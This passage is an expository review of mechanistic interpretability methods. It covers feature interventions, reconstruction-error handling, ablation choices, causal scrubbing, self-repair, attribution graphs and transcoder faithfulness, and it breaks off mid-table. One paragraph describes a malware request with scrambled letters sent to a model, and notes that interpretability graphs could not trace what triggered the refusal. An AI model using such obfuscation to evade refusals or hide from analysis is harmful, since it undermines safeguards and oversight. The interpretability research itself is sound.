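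Researchers usually measure a feature's effect on the output by changing the feature and observing the result. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this for SAE features that respond to a single token. Deleting such a feature lowered the model's score for its token in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer they tested. This kind of experiment doesn't require modeling how the remainder varies with the feature, so researchers have had little reason to develop an alternative.

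Orthogonal estimates could still be useful where experiments are impossible or misleading. An analyst may have only a record of the activations, or may worry that edited activations are unlike any that the network normally produces. The outcome may also be something that happens after the model answers, such as whether a user follows its advice.

Networks are also a good place to test the method, because researchers can run experiments on them. A researcher could record a feature, a summary of the remainder and the log-odds of refusal on many prompts, and estimate $\theta$ with cross-fitting. They could then rerun the prompts with the feature raised by one unit and everything else in the layer held fixed, and average the changes in the log-odds. If the effect varies between prompts, this average should weight each prompt by the square of the feature's residual, $(D - m(X))^2$, to match what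 $\theta$ measures. If the feature's effect is close to linear, any large difference between the average and the estimate of $\theta$ would be an error in the estimate.

This test would be easier than the studies of voters and readers in one respect. The activations of all tokens at a layer determine the output, so a researcher who recorded them all would have no hidden confounder. The researcher would still need a summary of those activations that removes the bias but doesn't predict the feature almost perfectly.

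## Interventions that keep, remove or resample the remainder

Researchers can set a feature directly and rerun the same prompt, which seems to make statistical correction unnecessary. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather.

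In the running example, where $Y = D + 0.5U$, a prompt with $D = 2$ and $U = 1.2$ gives an output of 2.6. If the researcher sets $D$ to 3 and leaves $U$ alone, the output becomes 3.6. The difference of 1 is the true effect, and the researcher can measure it with one prompt and no model of $U$.

Experiments are therefore usually the better choice when they are possible. But calling the result "the effect of the feature" makes three assumptions, each of which can be false: that only the feature changed, that the altered activation is one the network could produce, and that the effect doesn't depend on the remainder.

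### Keeping the reconstruction error in place

If a researcher raises feature $i$ by $\Delta$ and gives the network the SAE's edited reconstruction, the activation loses its error $e$ as well:

$$h_{\text{drop}} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j + \Delta d_i = h - e + \Delta d_i.$$

Adding $e$ back, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend, gives the error-preserving edit:

$$h_{\text{keep}} = h + \Delta d_i.$$

The SAE's reconstruction cancels out, so its overall accuracy doesn't matter. The researcher needs only the feature's direction and the size of the change.

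Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, the edit that keeps the error shifts the output by $\Delta\, g \cdot d_i$, and the edit that drops it shifts the output by $\Delta\, g \cdot d_i - g \cdot e$. Dropping the error therefore adds a bias of $-g \cdot e$, which doesn't depend on $\Delta$ and so matters most when the edit is small.

Suppose that $U$ in the running example lies entirely in the reconstruction error. On the prompt with $D = 2$ and $U = 1.2$, the edits give these outputs, with the change from the original 2.6 in brackets:

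| Edit | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 (0) | 2.0 (−0.6) |
| Raise $D$ by 1 | 3.6 (+1) | 3.0 (+0.4) |
| Delete $D$ | 0.6 (−2) | 0 (−2.6) |

Deleting both $D$ and the remainder lowers the output by 2.6, or 1.3 per unit of $D$. This per-unit effect equals the slope of the short regression, because $U$ averages $0.6D$ on prompts with a given $D$. Deleting the remainder along with the feature therefore brings back the omitted-variable bias.

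The first row is a null edit, Lamsiyah and colleagues' term for an edit that leaves every feature at its original strength. It shows how much damage dropping the error does before the researcher changes anything. Researchers already use error-preserving edits on language models, including in experiments by Tiwari and colleagues and by Feldman and colleagues.

### Other features that move too

The error-preserving edit moves the activation only along $d_i$, but the directions of other features may overlap with $d_i$. Suppose the edited feature has direction (1, 0), and later layers read a second feature by projecting the activation onto (0.6, 0.8). Raising the first feature by 1 then raises the second reading by 0.6. If the output rises by 1 per unit of the first feature and 0.5 per unit of the second, the measured effect is $1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$, even if the two features are unrelated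 across prompts.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, bound the effect of this interference. They assume that the activation is exactly a sum of $N$ unit-length feature directions and that the network reads each feature by projection. They compare the output probabilities after a perfectly isolated edit of size $\delta$ with those after the real edit. Averaged over features, overlap between the edited feature and the others adds at most

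$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A\|^2\,\delta^2\,(N-1)\,\mu$$

to the expected squared difference. Here $\mu$ is the average squared overlap between two directions, and $\|A\|$ is the most that the map from features to output scores can stretch a vector.

The overlap can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions. The Welch bound implies that $(N-1)\mu$ is at least $N/d - 1$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For an SAE with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, this lower bound is about 27. The squared changes in all the other readings therefore add up to at least 27 times the squared change in the edited feature, on average. Each change can be small, with a typical overlap of about 0.02, so the changes might not affect later layers, but this has to be tested empirically.

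Miller and colleagues trained SAEs with a penalty on overlap, inserted them into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, then adapted the model around them using maths problems. In one problem, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with a feature for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still got the right answer, 624 pages. They report, based on 12 features for first names, that the penalty made edits more isolated without reducing accuracy. However, all information in these adapted models had to pass through the SAE, so there was no reconstruction error to preserve. The experiment shows that one can train a network to have more separable features, but not that edits to an ordinary network are isolated.

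*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), argues that in ordinary networks, interventions on many proposed features affect several behaviours at once, and that the same intervention often works on one input but fails on a similar one.

### States the network would never be in

Even a precise edit can produce an activation that no prompt would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. They also found that activations produced by three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, differed measurably from natural ones.

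The departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But if it activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, as in the two-coordinate example from Makelov and colleagues, the intervention can produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect when a successful intervention relies on a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had relied on them.

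On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard measures of how far an edited activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. The interventions that used a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

Liu and Chen's own check reruns the intervention while keeping each neuron in later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The check had AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neuron values was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also accounts for combinations did better in some cases, but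 no version was reliable.

Methods that search for a successful intervention are especially prone to this problem. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the answer a hypothesis predicts. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were the more detectable kind, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly from them.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one variant of DAS on a grammar task, but this variant could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The check would have missed pathways that activate only under an unusual combination of values.

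### When the effect depends on the remainder

Now suppose that the feature and the remainder interact:

$$Y = D + 0.5U + 0.4DU.$$

Raising $D$ by one unit while holding $U$ fixed changes the output by $1 + 0.4U$. This effect is 1 when $U$ is at its mean of 0, but it averages 1.48 on inputs where $D = 2$, because $U$ averages 1.2 on those inputs.

Adding a "dangerous request" feature to harmless prompts, where $U$ is near 0, raises refusal by about 1 per unit, while deleting it from prompts where it was strong lowers refusal by about 1.48 per unit. Steering experiments can therefore understate a feature's effect on the inputs that normally activate it.

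Patching has the same ambiguity. Suppose one prompt has $D = 2$ and $U = 1.2$, with an output of 3.56, and another has $D = U = 0$, with an output of 0. Copying $D = 2$ into the second prompt, called denoising, raises its output by 2. Copying $D = 0$ into the first, called noising, lowers its output by 2.96. The two effects differ by 0.96, which is $0.4 \times 2 \times 1.2$, the interaction coefficient times the differences in $D$ and $U$ between the prompts.

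Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising in general measures the denoising effect plus an interaction between the patched component and the rest of the network. The interaction is at most the product of the distance the component moves, the distance everything that bypasses it moves, and the maximum curvature of the later computation. It is zero if the contributions of the component and of what bypasses it simply add.

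One study compared noising and denoising on the attention heads of GPT-2 small (the parallel units that make up an attention step). One task was indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the second prompt contained no repeated name, noising and denoising ranked the heads differently, with a rank correlation of 0.51. The head with the largest denoising effect, 2.58, had a noising effect of only 0.29. On a grammar task where the two prompts differed by one word, the correlation was 0.996.

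Nearly identical prompts reduce the interaction but can also hide part of the mechanism. If the second prompt only swaps the two names, it still repeats a name, so some of the heads that process the repetition no longer rank as important under noising.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

To test whether a component matters, researchers often replace its value with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another randomly chosen prompt. Each choice combines the remainder with a different feature value and can give a different measure of importance, even when the output is linear. The table gives the average squared change in $Y = D + 0.5U$ from replacing $D$, which has variance 1, while $U$ stays fixed.

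| Ablation | $D$ has mean 0 | $D$ has mean 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 10 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resampling | 2 | 2 |

Zero ablation removes a component's average value as well as its variation. This may be reasonable for an SAE feature, which is zero on most inputs, but not for a neuron that is always far from zero. Mean ablation removes only the variation, though the average may be a value that no prompt produces. Resampling uses only real values but adds variation, which doubles the average squared change compared with mean ablation. It also pairs the new $D$ with the old $U$, a combination that may rarely occur.

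*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all three interventions on one scale, using pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. A neuron's original value has a dose of $+1$, its value on the other statement $-1$, and the midpoint 0. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, so replacing 5 with $v$ gives a dose of $v - 4$. Zero ablation therefore gives a dose of $-4$, which reverses the signal about truth and makes it four times as strong, rather than removing it. If the neuron's values were 1 and −1, zero ablation would remove the signal exactly.

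### Causal scrubbing

Resampling can also test a claim that nothing outside the interpretation matters. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an interpretation as a claim about which activations a researcher can replace without changing the network's behaviour. The researcher writes down the proposed computation and replaces the activations that should be irrelevant to it with activations from other inputs. The researcher may also replace relevant activations, provided the other inputs share the property that supposedly matters. If the interpretation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

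In the running example, one hypothesis is that the output depends only on $D$. Keeping each prompt's $D$ and drawing $U$ from a random prompt produces a mean squared change in the output of $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. Replacing the whole output with that of a random prompt would give $2 \times 1.85 = 3.7$. The hypothesis therefore recovers $1 - 0.5/3.7 \approx 86\%$ of the behaviour. The hypothesis that only $U$ matters recovers 46%.

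The short regression attributed 91% of the output's variance to $D$, partly because $D$ predicts $U$. Scrubbing breaks the link between $D$ and $U$, so its figure of 86% excludes what $D$ explains only by predicting $U$. Even so, $U$ could have an important effect on particular inputs. Causal scrubbing also usually compares average loss, so improvements on some prompts can hide damage on others.

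Redwood Research used the method to refine an account of induction in a small language model. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after A if "AB" appeared earlier.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a simpler test of the same kind on the published circuit for indirect object identification, which includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. When they replaced the outputs of the other 118 heads with those from a prompt with no repeated name, the model's preference for the correct name fell by 1.44. Replacing only the circuit's heads lowered it by 4.75, but replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68. Replacing the other heads therefore raised the preference by about 1.08 when the circuit's heads had already been replaced. Since the unexplained heads increase the preference for the correct name when the circuit is intact and reduce it when it isn't, no single number describes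 their influence.

### Later layers that compensate

An intervention that leaves the rest of its own layer alone can still change what later layers compute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backup mechanisms.

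Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the drop in that score after the head was ablated. If the head contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. They found repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

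LayerNorm, which rescales the activation before the model computes its output, may have produced 30% of the repair. Removing a head tends to shorten the activation, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, this amplification occurred 91% of the time with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and always with zero ablation.

An important component can look unimportant if others compensate when it is removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 small. The model's preference for that name changed by only 0.28 from an original 2.57. Removing these heads together with eight documented backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

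Gong and colleagues find backup heads by deleting each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads, and ranking candidates by how much the effect grows. This identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. A perfectly dormant backup has no effect in the intact network, so deleting it there can't distinguish it from an irrelevant head. The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

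Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on after an ablation. Suppose a feature contributes $D$ directly to the output, and a later component always adds $V = -0.6D$, so the output is $D + V$. Deleting the feature changes the output by only 0.4 per unit of $D$, instead of 1, because the deletion also removes $V$'s opposing contribution. The later component is following the same rule as before, although the smaller change looks like repair.

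The researchers tested the idea in four language models by changing the neurons that carry most of the true-or-false signal by different amounts, or doses. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two others, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The lines hold only between doses of −1 and +1. The researchers had also selected directions associated with words for truth or falsity, so the result may not apply to other behaviours.

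Other results only partly support this account. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the backup response in Pythia-410M grew as researchers removed ten heads one at a time, which fits a gradual response. But cutting only the direct connections from those heads to the backups did not reproduce the response. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the heads usually described as backups in GPT-2 small had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. The effect of another backup head grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when they ablated the main heads.

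In the example with $V$, freezing later components at their original values gives a direct effect of 1, and letting them respond gives a total effect of 0.4. A small total effect is therefore not evidence that the network doesn't use the feature.

### Correcting a cheap estimate with a few exact interventions

Exact interventions take a lot of compute when there are many features, because each one requires rerunning the network. Attribution patching takes less compute because it multiplies the gradient by the proposed change, so one backward pass gives approximate effects for every feature. The approximation can be badly wrong if the output responds nonlinearly to the change.

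Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining the two. The researcher calculates the cheap estimate $c_i$ on a large number of prompts $N$, and also measures the exact effect $t_i$ on a separate random sample of $n$ prompts. The combined estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{large set}} c_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (t_i - c_i).$$

Suppose the low-compute estimate averages 1.30 over 10,000 prompts. On 100 other prompts it averages 1.35, while the exact effect averages 1.07. The correction is −0.28, so the combined estimate is 1.02.

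If both estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8 across prompts, the exact measurements alone have a standard error of 0.08. If the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.022. Exact measurements alone would need nearly 1,400 prompts to reach the same precision.

The orthogonal score in the retirement-plan simulations has a similar form, but there the analyst had to estimate how likely each household was to be eligible. Here the researcher randomly chooses which prompts to measure exactly, so the selection probabilities are known and poor overlap isn't a problem. An inaccurate approximation makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

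The correction cannot fix flaws in the exact intervention. If that intervention drops the reconstruction error, the combined estimate will be precise but will measure the wrong quantity. Attribution patching and ordinary patching already supply the two measurements the method needs, but none of the intervention studies described above combines them this way.

### Cancelling side effects by editing twice

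Sometimes a researcher can't undo the side effects of an edit. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They want to measure how much a property of an answer, such as its sentiment, affects the score. They ask a language model to rewrite the answer with only that property changed, but it often makes other changes too, such as correcting typos.

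To measure how a property affects an answer's score, researchers can rewrite the answer to change the property, rewrite it again to restore the property, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. In one test, the property was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. A review that started with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. The first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither has typos.

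Reber and colleagues then added typos to more and more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. As they did, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On real reward models, their method found much smaller effects of answer length than a plain comparison of long and short answers.

The proof that the method works assumes that the side effects of rewriting have the same distribution in both directions. This assumption would fail if making an answer more helpful added facts that the reverse rewrite didn't add. The proof also assumes that the side effects add to the score independently of the property being tested.

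RATE edits text and has not been used to edit activations, but comparing an SAE's edited reconstruction with its unedited one follows the same logic. Both reconstructions lack $e$, so the damage from dropping it cancels if the output is additive. In the first table, this gives $3.0 - 2.0 = 1$, the correct effect. If the output includes the interaction $0.4DU$, the comparison still gives 1, but the correct effect on that prompt is 1.48. Inside a network, researchers can avoid this error by adding $e$ back.

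## Circuits that contain unexplained error terms

An experiment on a single feature can hold the reconstruction error fixed and otherwise ignore it. A circuit is meant to show how a behaviour arises, so its diagram has to include the error. Circuit diagrams usually do this with error nodes, each of which represents the reconstruction error at one point in the network and has no interpretation.

### Sparse feature circuits

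Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used error nodes to study Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer. Each activation is exactly the sum of its SAE features and its error, so they could treat both as parts of the model's computation. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the activations' variance.

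The method scores each node, whether feature or error, by how much the output changes when the node takes its value from a contrasting prompt. For subject-verb agreement, the prompts might be "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output is the model's preference for "are" over "is". The researchers estimated these effects with a more accurate version of attribution patching. Nodes whose effects exceed a chosen threshold form the circuit.

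Two scores describe how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ captures. Let $s(C)$ be the average output when every node outside $C$ stays at its average value, so that only the nodes in $C$ respond to the prompt. With $M$ for the whole model and $\emptyset$ for the empty circuit,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(C) - s(\emptyset)}{s(M) - s(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{s(M \setminus C) - s(\emptyset)}{s(M) - s(\emptyset)}.$$

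A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness score is 0 because the nodes outside the circuit should be unable to produce the behaviour.

Either score can fall outside the range 0 to 1. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' test of the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, replacing the other heads caused a drop of 1.44, replacing the circuit caused a drop of 4.75, and replacing all heads caused a drop of 3.68. These drops give a faithfulness of $(3.68 - 1.44)/3.68 \approx 0.61$ and a completeness of $(3.68 - 4.75)/3.68 \approx -0.29$. Completeness is negative because the other heads push the output away from the correct name when the circuit is replaced.

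Marks and colleagues found that, on average over four agreement tasks, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of Pythia's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. But the feature circuits could include error nodes, which are vectors of 512 numbers, while a feature or neuron is a single number. The researchers therefore also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a circuit could reach. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage, probably because each contains unexplained information added by only one component, while a residual-stream error can contain unexplained information from all the earlier layers.

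However, the SAE errors alone weren't enough for the model to do the task, since ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated its performance even when all the errors stayed in place.

The circuit that the paper interprets in detail captures much less of the model's behaviour than these averages suggest. It handles agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that follows has to match "athlete". The researchers raised the threshold to keep the number of nodes they had to label manageable. This left 86 nodes, some of them error nodes, and a faithfulness of 0.21, which means the circuit recovers about a fifth of the behaviour. The paper's account of how the model finds the subject's number and carries it past the clause rests on this circuit, although the 0.21 figure does not apply to the method in general.

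A partial account can be enough for a limited purpose. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They deleted the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% would mean no relation. The deleted features only had to carry most of the gender information the classifier used, which the test on balanced data checked directly, so a complete explanation of the classifier wasn't necessary.

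### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains a model's output on one prompt at a time. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts with easy answers. Small errors can compound as they pass from layer to layer.

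For each prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model that reproduces every activation and output of the original model exactly on that prompt. To do this, they record the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and its normalisation scaling factors, and hold both fixed. They also calculate the transcoder's error at every layer and token and add it back as a constant.

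With those quantities frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the errors. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader cannot trace them further back.

The exact match with the model is not evidence that the transcoder is right, because the error nodes add back whatever it gets wrong. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also match the model exactly, because the error nodes would supply every MLP output.

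Sometimes error nodes hide the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware and gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but it could not show what had activated them because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Transcoders are likely to do badly on text so unlike their training data, and attackers have a reason to write such text.

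The frozen attention patterns hide other parts of the mechanism without creating any error nodes. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature on the tokens after option B. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step worked by changing where the model attended.

### Replacement and completeness scores

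Researchers use two scores to summarise how much of an attribution graph consists of errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both exactly. The calculation first divides the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its normalised edges. Every path, traced backwards from the output, ends at either a prompt token or an error node.

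The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come directly from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. A high completeness score is good here, unlike in sparse feature circuits.

Consider a graph with a token, an error node, a feature and an output. The feature receives 3 from the token and 1 from the error, so its shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The output receives 4 from the feature and 1 from the error, so its shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Only one path runs from the token to the output, which gives

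$$\text{replacement} = 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6.$$

For completeness, the output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8, its influence on the output:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.78.$$

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors can enter at every step of a path. In a chain of five steps where each node gets 90% of its input from non-error nodes, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

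Those numbers are close to current results. In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base on 100 prompts. The transcoders differ in how they choose which features are active. JumpReLU uses a learned threshold for each feature, and the three TopK methods keep the strongest features in each layer, across all layers, or across all layers and a whole batch of tokens.

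| Transcoder | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best of these, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. JumpReLU leaves the most variance unexplained but has the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to JumpReLU's larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes that avoid the error nodes.

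People usually read a smaller graph than the one these scores measure, because full graphs are too large to inspect and researchers remove the less influential nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27, counting the removed nodes as errors.

The size of the error also depends on the unit of analysis. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains SAEs on the average activation over a whole turn to make graphs of long conversations more compact. The SAE's squared error is 9.7% of the squared length of these averages. When the same SAE reconstructs individual tokens, the figure is 180%, which is worse than predicting zero.

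Both scores ignore signs, so they can understate an error node's share of the net input. Suppose an output receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. Features supply 19/20, or 95%, of the gross input, but the error node supplies half of the net input of 2.

### What a path through named features proves

A path from a token through named features to the output shows one contribution to that output in the local replacement model for a given prompt, where the attention patterns, scaling factors and errors are frozen. In the original model, changing a feature can also change the later errors.

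In the earlier example, a later component offsets a feature's contribution $D$ by adding $-0.6D$. If that component is an MLP and the transcoder misses its response completely, the graph shows the response as an error node with no connection to the feature. The graph then predicts a total effect of 1 per unit of $D$ instead of 0.4. If the MLP's response were $-1.5D$, raising $D$ by 1 would lower the output by 0.5. The path through the feature would still be real, but it would give the wrong sign for the feature's total effect.

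A strong named path is therefore evidence of a direct contribution. Testing claims about the feature's total effect, or about how the model mainly produces the answer, requires an experiment on the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues ran several such experiments. For pairs of features, they compared the graph's influence score with how much ablating the earlier feature affected the later one. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

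The graphs therefore predict nearby effects better than distant ones, and direction better than size. Larger transcoders had higher replacement and completeness scores, but their predictions about these changes were slightly worse in direction and clearly worse in size. The paper's case studies test broader claims, usually by changing a group of related features, using the layer where the intervention works best, and checking whether the effects go in the expected direction.

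### Accurate predictions from a different mechanism

A transcoder can also have no error at all on a prompt and still use a different mechanism from the layer it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. The layer computes

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

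where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features.

Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, in the transcoder's training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a single feature that recognises $p$ and produces all three ones. The layer itself treats $p$ like any other input. Memorising $p$ reduces the training penalty on active features, because one feature replaces three.

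For example, suppose the memorised feature outputs $(1, 1, 1) \times \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ in the first three positions and no other feature is active near $p$. At $p$ the transcoder correctly outputs $(1, 1, 1)$. If $x_1$ falls to 0.5, the real layer outputs $(0.5, 1, 1)$, but the transcoder outputs $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. In the transcoder, the first input affects all three outputs, although it affects only one in the real layer.

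Error nodes cannot show this problem, because the error at $p$ is zero. Replacement and completeness scores would be as high as if the memorised feature fully explained the layer's output.

One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, the layer's Jacobian at $p$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere for the first three inputs, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. In Olah's experiment, penalising the difference removed the memorised feature, although some other features stayed slightly wrong. Olah describes the results as very preliminary and notes that training might lower the penalty without making the transcoder match the layer's computation more closely.

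Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent how a model computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a small logical model with a known mechanism and finds that these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones. The behaviour stays the same, but the explanation omits the intermediate steps.

Suppose layer 1 copies an input $x$ to $u$, and layer 2 copies $u$ to $v$. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both steps without error using one active feature instead of two, because that feature can read $x$ and write both $u$ and $v$. But if a researcher sets $u$ to zero between the layers, the real model gives $v = 0$, while the transcoder's feature still gives $v = x$.

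Shorter paths are also one of the main reasons to use cross-layer transcoders. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path length was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with transcoders trained on one layer at a time. They acknowledge that merging repeated steps makes graphs easier to read but can hide interactions in the model.

### Circuits made of neurons

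Building circuits from the model's own neurons avoids reconstruction error and the risk that a transcoder introduces a mechanism the model doesn't use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output. Circuits built from the values inside the MLP, before its final linear step, were about 100 times smaller.

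They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues used, choosing nodes on 300 pairs of prompts per task and evaluating them on 40 others. They also replaced the usual gradient-based scores with relevance patching (RelP), which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when it calculates each neuron's contribution. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The SAE circuits in the comparison could include error nodes, but the neuron circuits did not need them.

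A neuron circuit is still partly unexplained if nobody can say what most of its neurons do. To study how the instruction-tuned version of the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, and steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer. This is good evidence about what those groups do, but the other 234 neurons are in practice unexplained, as an error node is, although researchers have the advantage of being able to study the neurons one at a time.

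### Whether circuits recur and belong to one task

High faithfulness doesn't show that a model solves different examples of a task in the same way, or that a circuit serves only one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions.

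For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. The circuit for a task contained the nodes selected in at least half of the task's examples. They ran the analysis once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons. To measure specificity, they deleted circuits and checked the model's accuracy on 200 new examples.

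| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
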